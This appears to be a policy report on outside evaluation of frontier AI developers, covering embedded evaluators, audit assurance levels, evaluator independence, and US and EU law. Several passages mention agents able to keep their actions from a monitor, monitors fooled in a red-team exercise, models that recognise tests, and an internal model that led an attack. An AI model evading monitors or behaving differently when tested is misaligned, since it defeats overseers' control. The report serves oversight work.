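| Training data, logs and records of computing use | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the company has trained models it didn't mention | Whether staff follow the company's rules |
| Internal documents, decision records and staff | Whether a release went through the checks the company describes | Whatever the company withholds |

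An evaluator with access to only the public product often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. Switching the filters off shows what an attacker who got past them could do. But a model's answers alone are weaker evidence about deception now that models often recognise tests, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues.

Deeper access can help outside evaluators find more flaws, as a review of OpenAI's agent monitoring system showed in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An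 ordinary user would have had little chance of finding that weakness, because the system monitored OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the repairs.

Documents and interviews let an evaluator examine a developer's reasoning as well as its model. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such a review still depends on what the company chooses to share. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) notes that a later Anthropic report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including a survey of how staff used the model. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

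The deepest technical access isn't always the most useful. Outside evaluators could have found OpenAI's missed warning in June by reading a log of past alerts and talking for an hour with the people on duty, but not by studying the models' internals.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give based on its access, time and methods. They made the cost estimates themselves and stress that these are very uncertain.

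| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks. Answers and reasoning from several versions, filters that can be switched off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need better elicitation; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
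| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; test results picked because they look good | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full internals of every model, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
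| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in what auditors must take on trust. At AAL-1, they mostly accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence, for instance by rerunning some of the company's tests, but still assume that their sample is representative and that nobody is deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would catch most deception, though a very sceptical reader still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even against a well-funded, determined deceiver, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms control treaties.

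They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to either. By Hugging Face's estimate, a $1 million audit would cost 1% to 2% as much as training a frontier model.

The upper two levels are harder because auditors must show that something does not exist, such as a secret training run. They must account for essentially all of a company's computing, and a company that wanted to hide a run could leave it out of an ordinary log. AAL-3 therefore calls for computing records backed by cryptographic proof of what the processors did. At AAL-4, auditors would also have to check the processors for tampering, partly by destroying samples to inspect them.

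Much of this technology isn't ready. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that lets an evaluator and a developer keep secrets from each other, but only on small models outside normal operation. The organisations would also have to change, because AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors working for years, funded by someone other than the company they audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls the two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible for now in its summary, but its detailed discussion is slightly softer on AAL-3, calling it at least very difficult. In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

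### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access". The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

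Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
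- The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR, with a team of six, is the only evaluator in it.

The METR team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The team's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

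OpenAI followed on 16 November with four arrangements. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic and with the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Staff and duration | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | One person each, accompanied on site; three weeks | METR takes none | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
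| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an internal risk assessor's | Six people; duration unclear | METR takes none | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may contest publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people; four months | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
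| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI approves each person; six weeks | None; OpenAI pays for computing | Own report after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | METR takes none | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
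| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

METR says it accepts no pay for this kind of work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens.

Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its six-week pilot with OpenAI. Its staff can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

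Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. This rule has some merit because an employee can be mistaken or know only part of a story. It also means a warning from inside the company may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI wouldn't confirm a statement.

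Most of these arrangements fall between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. Transluce's pilot is as short as an AAL-1 audit but includes the transcripts and safety case documents that belong to AAL-2. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, though the rating also depends on whether the team can rerun Anthropic's tests and remove its safeguards. None comes near AAL-3, where auditors could examine anything they wanted.

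Few results are available yet. The summer review came out on 22 October. Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months run well into 2027.

### Was this employee-like access?

At OpenAI, clearly not for all of them. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones reports. That proposal called for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

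In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

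OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

The lack of an agreed standard doesn't explain the gap between Altman's promise and the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators two months earlier, and Altman himself had set the access that employees have as the standard for his promise. Anthropic gave METR access much closer to that a month earlier, also without an agreed standard, though this comparison rests mostly on Anthropic's own description of its programme.

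One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that four organisations with different methods will look at different parts of the problem. thezvi thinks people should welcome the pilots, since OpenAI is holding them voluntarily, but also say plainly that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He hopes OpenAI will use them as a step towards fuller access.

Full access also has practical limits. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, warns in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". Six people can't read everything a frontier developer writes, so they still have to choose what to read, though full access lets them make that choice themselves.

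### Which limits do the developers' reasons justify?

Developers say they restrict evaluators mainly to protect trade secrets, safeguard customers' data, and withhold details that would help attackers. All three reasons are legitimate, but they don't justify every restriction in these agreements.

Trade secrets are the most difficult case. An evaluator may work with several competing developers, and even a hint about how one trains its models could be very valuable to another. This justifies controls on how information leaves the company, such as company computers and binding confidentiality agreements. Anthropic also separates the six METR staff from the rest of METR, so that even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees. Brundage and colleagues point to a similar practice in company mergers, where a "clean team" examines a rival's confidential information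 but takes no part in decisions that the information could unfairly influence.

Such controls let evaluators see a lot while limiting what they can pass on. Restricting what they see needs a stronger reason, because trade secrets can be relevant to safety. Astra's looped architecture, for example, affects how much of the model's reasoning a monitor can read, so an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might misjudge that risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details by default but says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. This is a reasonable compromise, although Anthropic decides what counts as strong enough.

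The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure addresses a real conflict of interest, but it ties up scarce experts. Watching evaluators is harder to defend, because it may discourage employees from speaking frankly and it shows the developer what the evaluators are looking for. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, so that it can't prepare its models for them.

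Customer privacy is a strong reason to withhold identifiable conversations but a weaker reason to withhold all information about how customers use a system, because a developer could provide counts, summaries or records with personal details removed. If those aren't enough to test a claim about monitoring, the evaluator has to report that the claim remains unchecked.

Redacting dangerous details is justified, though sometimes only temporarily. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the weaknesses in its monitoring but agreed to publish only a broad summary. Publishing a method for evading the monitor before OpenAI had repaired it would have been reckless. The case for secrecy is weaker after the repair, though a similar method might still work elsewhere.

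None of the three reasons explains why the evaluators couldn't disclose that redactions had been made. They could have said that the company removed evidence about a certain conclusion without revealing the evidence. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future, and the later agreements with Apollo and Transluce allow those two evaluators to explain how redactions affected their work.

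The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is also too broad. A developer can reasonably want to hide an unreleased product's abilities from competitors, but it could do that by delaying publication or removing particular figures. OpenAI never meant to sell the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar tendency in such a model, its agreement would let it tell the board committee but not the public, even though the people at risk might be outside the company.

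A company can also refuse access without giving a good reason. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should then treat the refusal as evidence against the company's claim, as auditors do in other fields. This would discourage secrecy without forcing a developer to reveal anything.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is useful to outside evaluators only if the staff feel able to talk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

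Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

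OpenAI disputes this account. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said they remained committed to embedded evaluators and agreed with the letter that developers must keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring.

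Neither side has published the evidence that would settle their dispute. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers can describe what managers told them but may not know everything the investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true if someone broke a rule while doing work the company had asked for.

The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is right. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Employees who don't know what contact is allowed will probably avoid even some that is. OpenAI's list of approved contacts may help the people on it, because they know they have permission to speak, but it doesn't help an employee outside the list who has noticed a problem. The day before Anthropic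 announced its programme, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would protect such an employee better.

### Minimum conditions and the right to disclose limits

Besides AEF-1, its general standard, the AI Evaluator Forum has published a letter on embedded evaluations, dated 18 September 2026.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. It can be useful even when an evaluation doesn't meet every condition, because it gives evaluators a common way to describe what they lacked. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

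*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and that no frontier developer should own or govern them. It asks each company to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. It also calls for protection from retaliation and asks evaluators to be open about their methods, their access and the terms of their work. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

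An evaluator's right to disclose the limits of its own work matters because the same finding can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose an evaluator reports no sign of deception in 1,000 transcripts. If it drew them at random from everything the model did in a month, then by the earlier formula, deception it could recognise probably appears in fewer than 3 in 1,000 of that month's transcripts. If the company picked the transcripts, the result is almost no evidence about the rest. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the evaluator is allowed to describe how it got the transcripts.

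Evaluators may need to disclose limits beyond those in their contracts. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It stands by that report too, and calls for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should get to see.

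In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a harsh critique of AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard can't deal with the pressure to protect future access. An evaluator may soften a report to keep its access to the next model, even if nobody asks it to. He also says that AEF-1's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one. Tighter rules could close most of those gaps, but pressure over future access is harder to remove while the developer decides which evaluators to invite back.

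## Can evaluators be independent, and are there enough of them?

A developer can influence its evaluators by controlling their future access, but also by paying them, choosing them, offering them jobs or becoming friends with them. Evaluators also have very few staff, and some of the rules that would protect their independence would make it harder to recruit more.

### How a company can influence its evaluators

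An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep that client happy. Even METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, gets free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a *New York Times* profile reprinted in The Indian Express. Smaller evaluators may be more exposed to this pressure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an evaluator can come to rely on regular contracts from a single company.

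Donors can also influence evaluators, since an organisation that raises money to study catastrophic risks has some reason to find them, or at least to advertise its findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls one of its own studies "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". A sceptic could reasonably want some evaluators with different backers, though none of this makes the study wrong.

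Letting a developer choose its evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators examine the same evidence and rate a model's risk at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of ten. Their average is 4, but a developer that knows their habits can pick the one likely to give a 2. Evaluators who want work then have a reason to become more lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be favourable.

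METR depends on developers for access but has still criticised them. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had problems with sample size and framing. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other outside evaluator, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But METR is the best-known evaluator, so a developer that dropped it would attract attention, and a smaller organisation can't count on that protection.

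People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Such experience helps an evaluator know where to look. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave a developer may hold shares they can't sell for some time, so a harsh report could cost them money. Others may hope to work for the developer later. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should eventually make it easier for its former employees to sell theirs.

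Embedded evaluators also get to know the people they are judging. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which auditors come to see things as the company does.

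Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who interview the same staff for months will almost certainly form some relationships with them. An evaluation organization could rotate its embedded staff, or have colleagues who have never met the developer's employees review the evidence. But such a review would be hard under METR's terms at Anthropic, where the rest of METR can't see what the embedded team sees.

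### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, wiping out thousands of jobs and pensions. AI evaluators who also do other work for a developer face a similar conflict. Goodfire's embedded work at OpenAI, for instance, mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a collaboration than to an audit.

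The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system reacted to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A congressional investigation found that some of the employees acting for the FAA had known about safety concerns and hadn't passed them on. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but it relied on Boeing for much of the information it needed to decide whether to do so. An AI regulator without its own experts could become just as dependent on the companies it regulates.

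### A trial with pollution auditors

These two cases don't show how much better another arrangement would have worked. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial of a much simpler kind of audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

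Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, an audit firm could check the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, much less than the cost of taking the measurements.

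The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
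4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that had stayed in the old system. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| | The plant chooses and pays | Random assignment and central payment |
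|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported differently in each, so the drop didn't come simply from the new system attracting better auditors. The auditors were still not fully honest, as the 39% in the table shows.

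Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants responded to honest reports where they expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator warned of closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

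The result on pollution is less certain than the one on reporting, because it depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. Limiting the influence of those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. It is also unclear from the trial which of the four changes mattered most, since the plants received them as a package, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

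### What carries over to AI?

Rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. Gujarat had both safeguards, and more than a quarter of the readings were still false. The trial also suggests that reform can work without finding more honest auditors, since the same audit firms behaved differently when their incentives changed.

Random re-checks could help catch falsified results in some AI evaluations. Suppose a second team repeats a random 20% of an evaluator's results. If the evaluator has falsified five of them, the chance that the second team picks at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten falsified results, it is 89%.

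But a re-check needs something stable to measure. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment. Two AI evaluators can honestly get different results because they used different tools or token budgets, or because the developer changed the model between their tests. Re-checks therefore work better for transcripts and scores than for judgments such as whether a safeguard is adequate.

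Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing similar work in the first year of the trial. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks or deception, and they aren't interchangeable. The plants also had to submit an audit or risk closure, while an AI developer can usually turn away an evaluator it doesn't like. A central pool of funding would do little for METR, which depends on developers more for access than for money.

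### Staff and money

Some evaluators are now well funded. METR's *Updates*, a list of its announcements, records commitments of around $71 million over six months of 2026. Its largest earlier announcement of this kind, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024), reported about $17 million from a group of donors. The $71 million isn't an annual budget, because donors may pay it over several years.

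METR has more trouble finding people than money. In August 2026 it had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview with Barnes. She said METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money it needed, but couldn't find enough qualified researchers. Even if all 35 employees earned the top salary, their pay would total about $17.6 million a year, which the new commitments would cover for four years.

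Developers are far larger than METR. According to the same article, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July about the speed of AI progress, and these signatories alone outnumber METR's staff by 37 to one. The 150 product engineers Anthropic reassigned in the spring were more than four times METR's staff. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie put the yearly capital spending of leading AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. METR's $71 million is between 0.07% and 0.4% of that.

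Apollo is using six people for four months on an audit at OpenAI, a total of 24 person-months. By a rough calculation, METR's 35 employees could complete about 17 audits of that size a year if they did nothing else, and eight or nine if half of them did other work. Five developers that each released three major models a year would need 15. If a law suddenly required such an audit before every release, some developers might have to wait.

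The work also needs many kinds of expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because the auditors can't check work that none of them understands. Few evaluators could hire that range of specialists, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that they subcontract or form consortia. But a developer's secrets could leak from each additional organisation. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

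A small team can still find serious faults. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 and disabled or fooled existing monitors "with modest effort". The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. But one person testing one system learns little about the others. The security specialist Jacob Krell notes in Global Security Mag that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process.

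Evaluators can save some work by assessing a company at regular intervals instead of examining every model at its release, because one review of the company's monitoring can cover several models. METR considers this approach much more promising for risks from misaligned models. Better software also helps, and METR has published its system for running large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses.

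AI models can do some routine evaluation work, but they can't yet replace human judgment. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The shortage of experienced evaluators is therefore likely to last for some time, even if testing becomes more automated.

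### The price of strict rules

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods before people move from a developer to an auditor or back. Such rules reduce conflicts of interest, but they also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

Rules that are each reasonable can together leave an evaluator short of staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator wants to hire 30 people and finds 100 qualified candidates. Half have worked for a developer in the past two years, so a two-year cooling-off period leaves 50. If 15 of these hold shares in a developer, a ban on holding shares leaves 35. If a third of the rest decline because they would have to wait two years after leaving before they could join a developer, 23 remain.

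A narrower rule would let the evaluator hire recent employees of developers but keep them off assessments of their former employer. If the 50 in the example came equally from five developers, each assessment would lose only ten candidates. Shares would need a separate rule, because someone who owns part of OpenAI might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. The evaluator could require new staff to sell their shares as soon as they can and, until they do, bar them from any assessment that might affect the shares' value.

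It could also pay people during the waiting period after they leave. Paying ten former employees METR's top salary for a year would cost about $5 million, or 7% of the $71 million. For an evaluator that has found it easier to raise money than to hire people, this may be a good way to keep a strict rule without discouraging applicants.

### Who should pay, choose and strike off?

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can strike off a bad one |
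|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation, as now | Donors, the developer or both | Usually the developer | Nobody |
| Pooled levy | Developers together | The fund | The fund can refuse further work |
| Random assignment | A central pool | Chance, from an approved list | Whoever keeps the list |
| Government evaluators | Taxpayers | The government | The government |
| Public overseer of auditors | Whoever pays already | Whoever chooses already | The overseer |

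Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled levy. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and an independent non-profit would select assessors and pay them from the pool. An audit at AAL-2, the moderate assurance level, costs $1 million or more, so $10 million would pay for at most ten. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began in a similar way. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a joint association to inspect and insure boilers.

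A pool removes the financial tie between a company and its assessor, but assessors in general remain tied to the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial funding. If contributions remained voluntary, companies that disliked the fund's reports could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Money isn't METR's main problem, so an evaluator like it would benefit more from having someone other than the developer choose who does the evaluation.

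Government evaluators don't need the developers' money, and AISI is much larger than METR. But a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and few public bodies can offer salaries close to METR's. The US centre, CAISI, also gets access to unreleased models through agreements with the developers, so public funding alone doesn't stop evaluators from depending on developers for access.

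A public overseer would check the auditors themselves. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, as they still do. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar overseer for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

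The power to strike off auditors may be hard to use while there are so few of them. If only two organisations can carry out a certain test, striking one off would halve the capacity for that test. An overseer would also need milder penalties, such as fines, a ban on an individual auditor, or an order to have a second team repeat the work.

These arrangements can be combined. A compulsory levy could pay for evaluations, and the overseer could keep the list of qualified evaluators, assign them to developers and pay for random re-checks. A developer could object to an evaluator with a specific conflict of interest but couldn't choose its own. This would come close to the package that worked in Gujarat. However, some tests have only two or three qualified evaluators, so assignment for those could hardly be random. The system would also fail if developers could refuse the assigned evaluator access.

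## What does the law require, and who enforces it?

Only a law can force a developer to accept an evaluator it doesn't want, and in late 2026 hardly any law does. The main American statutes, in California, New York and Illinois, require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. The European Union requires more testing and can have a model taken off the market.

### The main laws side by side

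The California entries below follow the enacted texts, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the date SB 53 took effect.

| Law | Who must comply | Tests before release | Outside check | Incident reports | Penalties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; the safety duties cover those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations in training | Yes, including adversarial tests | Not under the Act itself | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
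| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own; the Act's apply | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A risk assessment by the developer's own method | No, but a large developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
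| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | No | No | Under SB 813, an auditor can lose its official designation | Signed 9 September 2026; SB 813's designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A risk assessment by the developer's own method | No | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |

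Illinois's SB 315 broadly follows California's SB 53 but adds annual audits from 2028. Until then, none of the three states requires an outsider to check a frontier developer's work.

The EU's rule on outside testing is in its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that don't sign have to show this another way. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have looked for suitable evaluators and failed to appoint any. Because so few evaluators are available, developers may use the second exception quite often.

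### How SB 53 works

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and its use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, it doesn't specify how many assessors a developer should use or what to show them.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published plan violates the law. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can change its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. It gave reasons other than the law, and nothing in SB 53 prevented the change.

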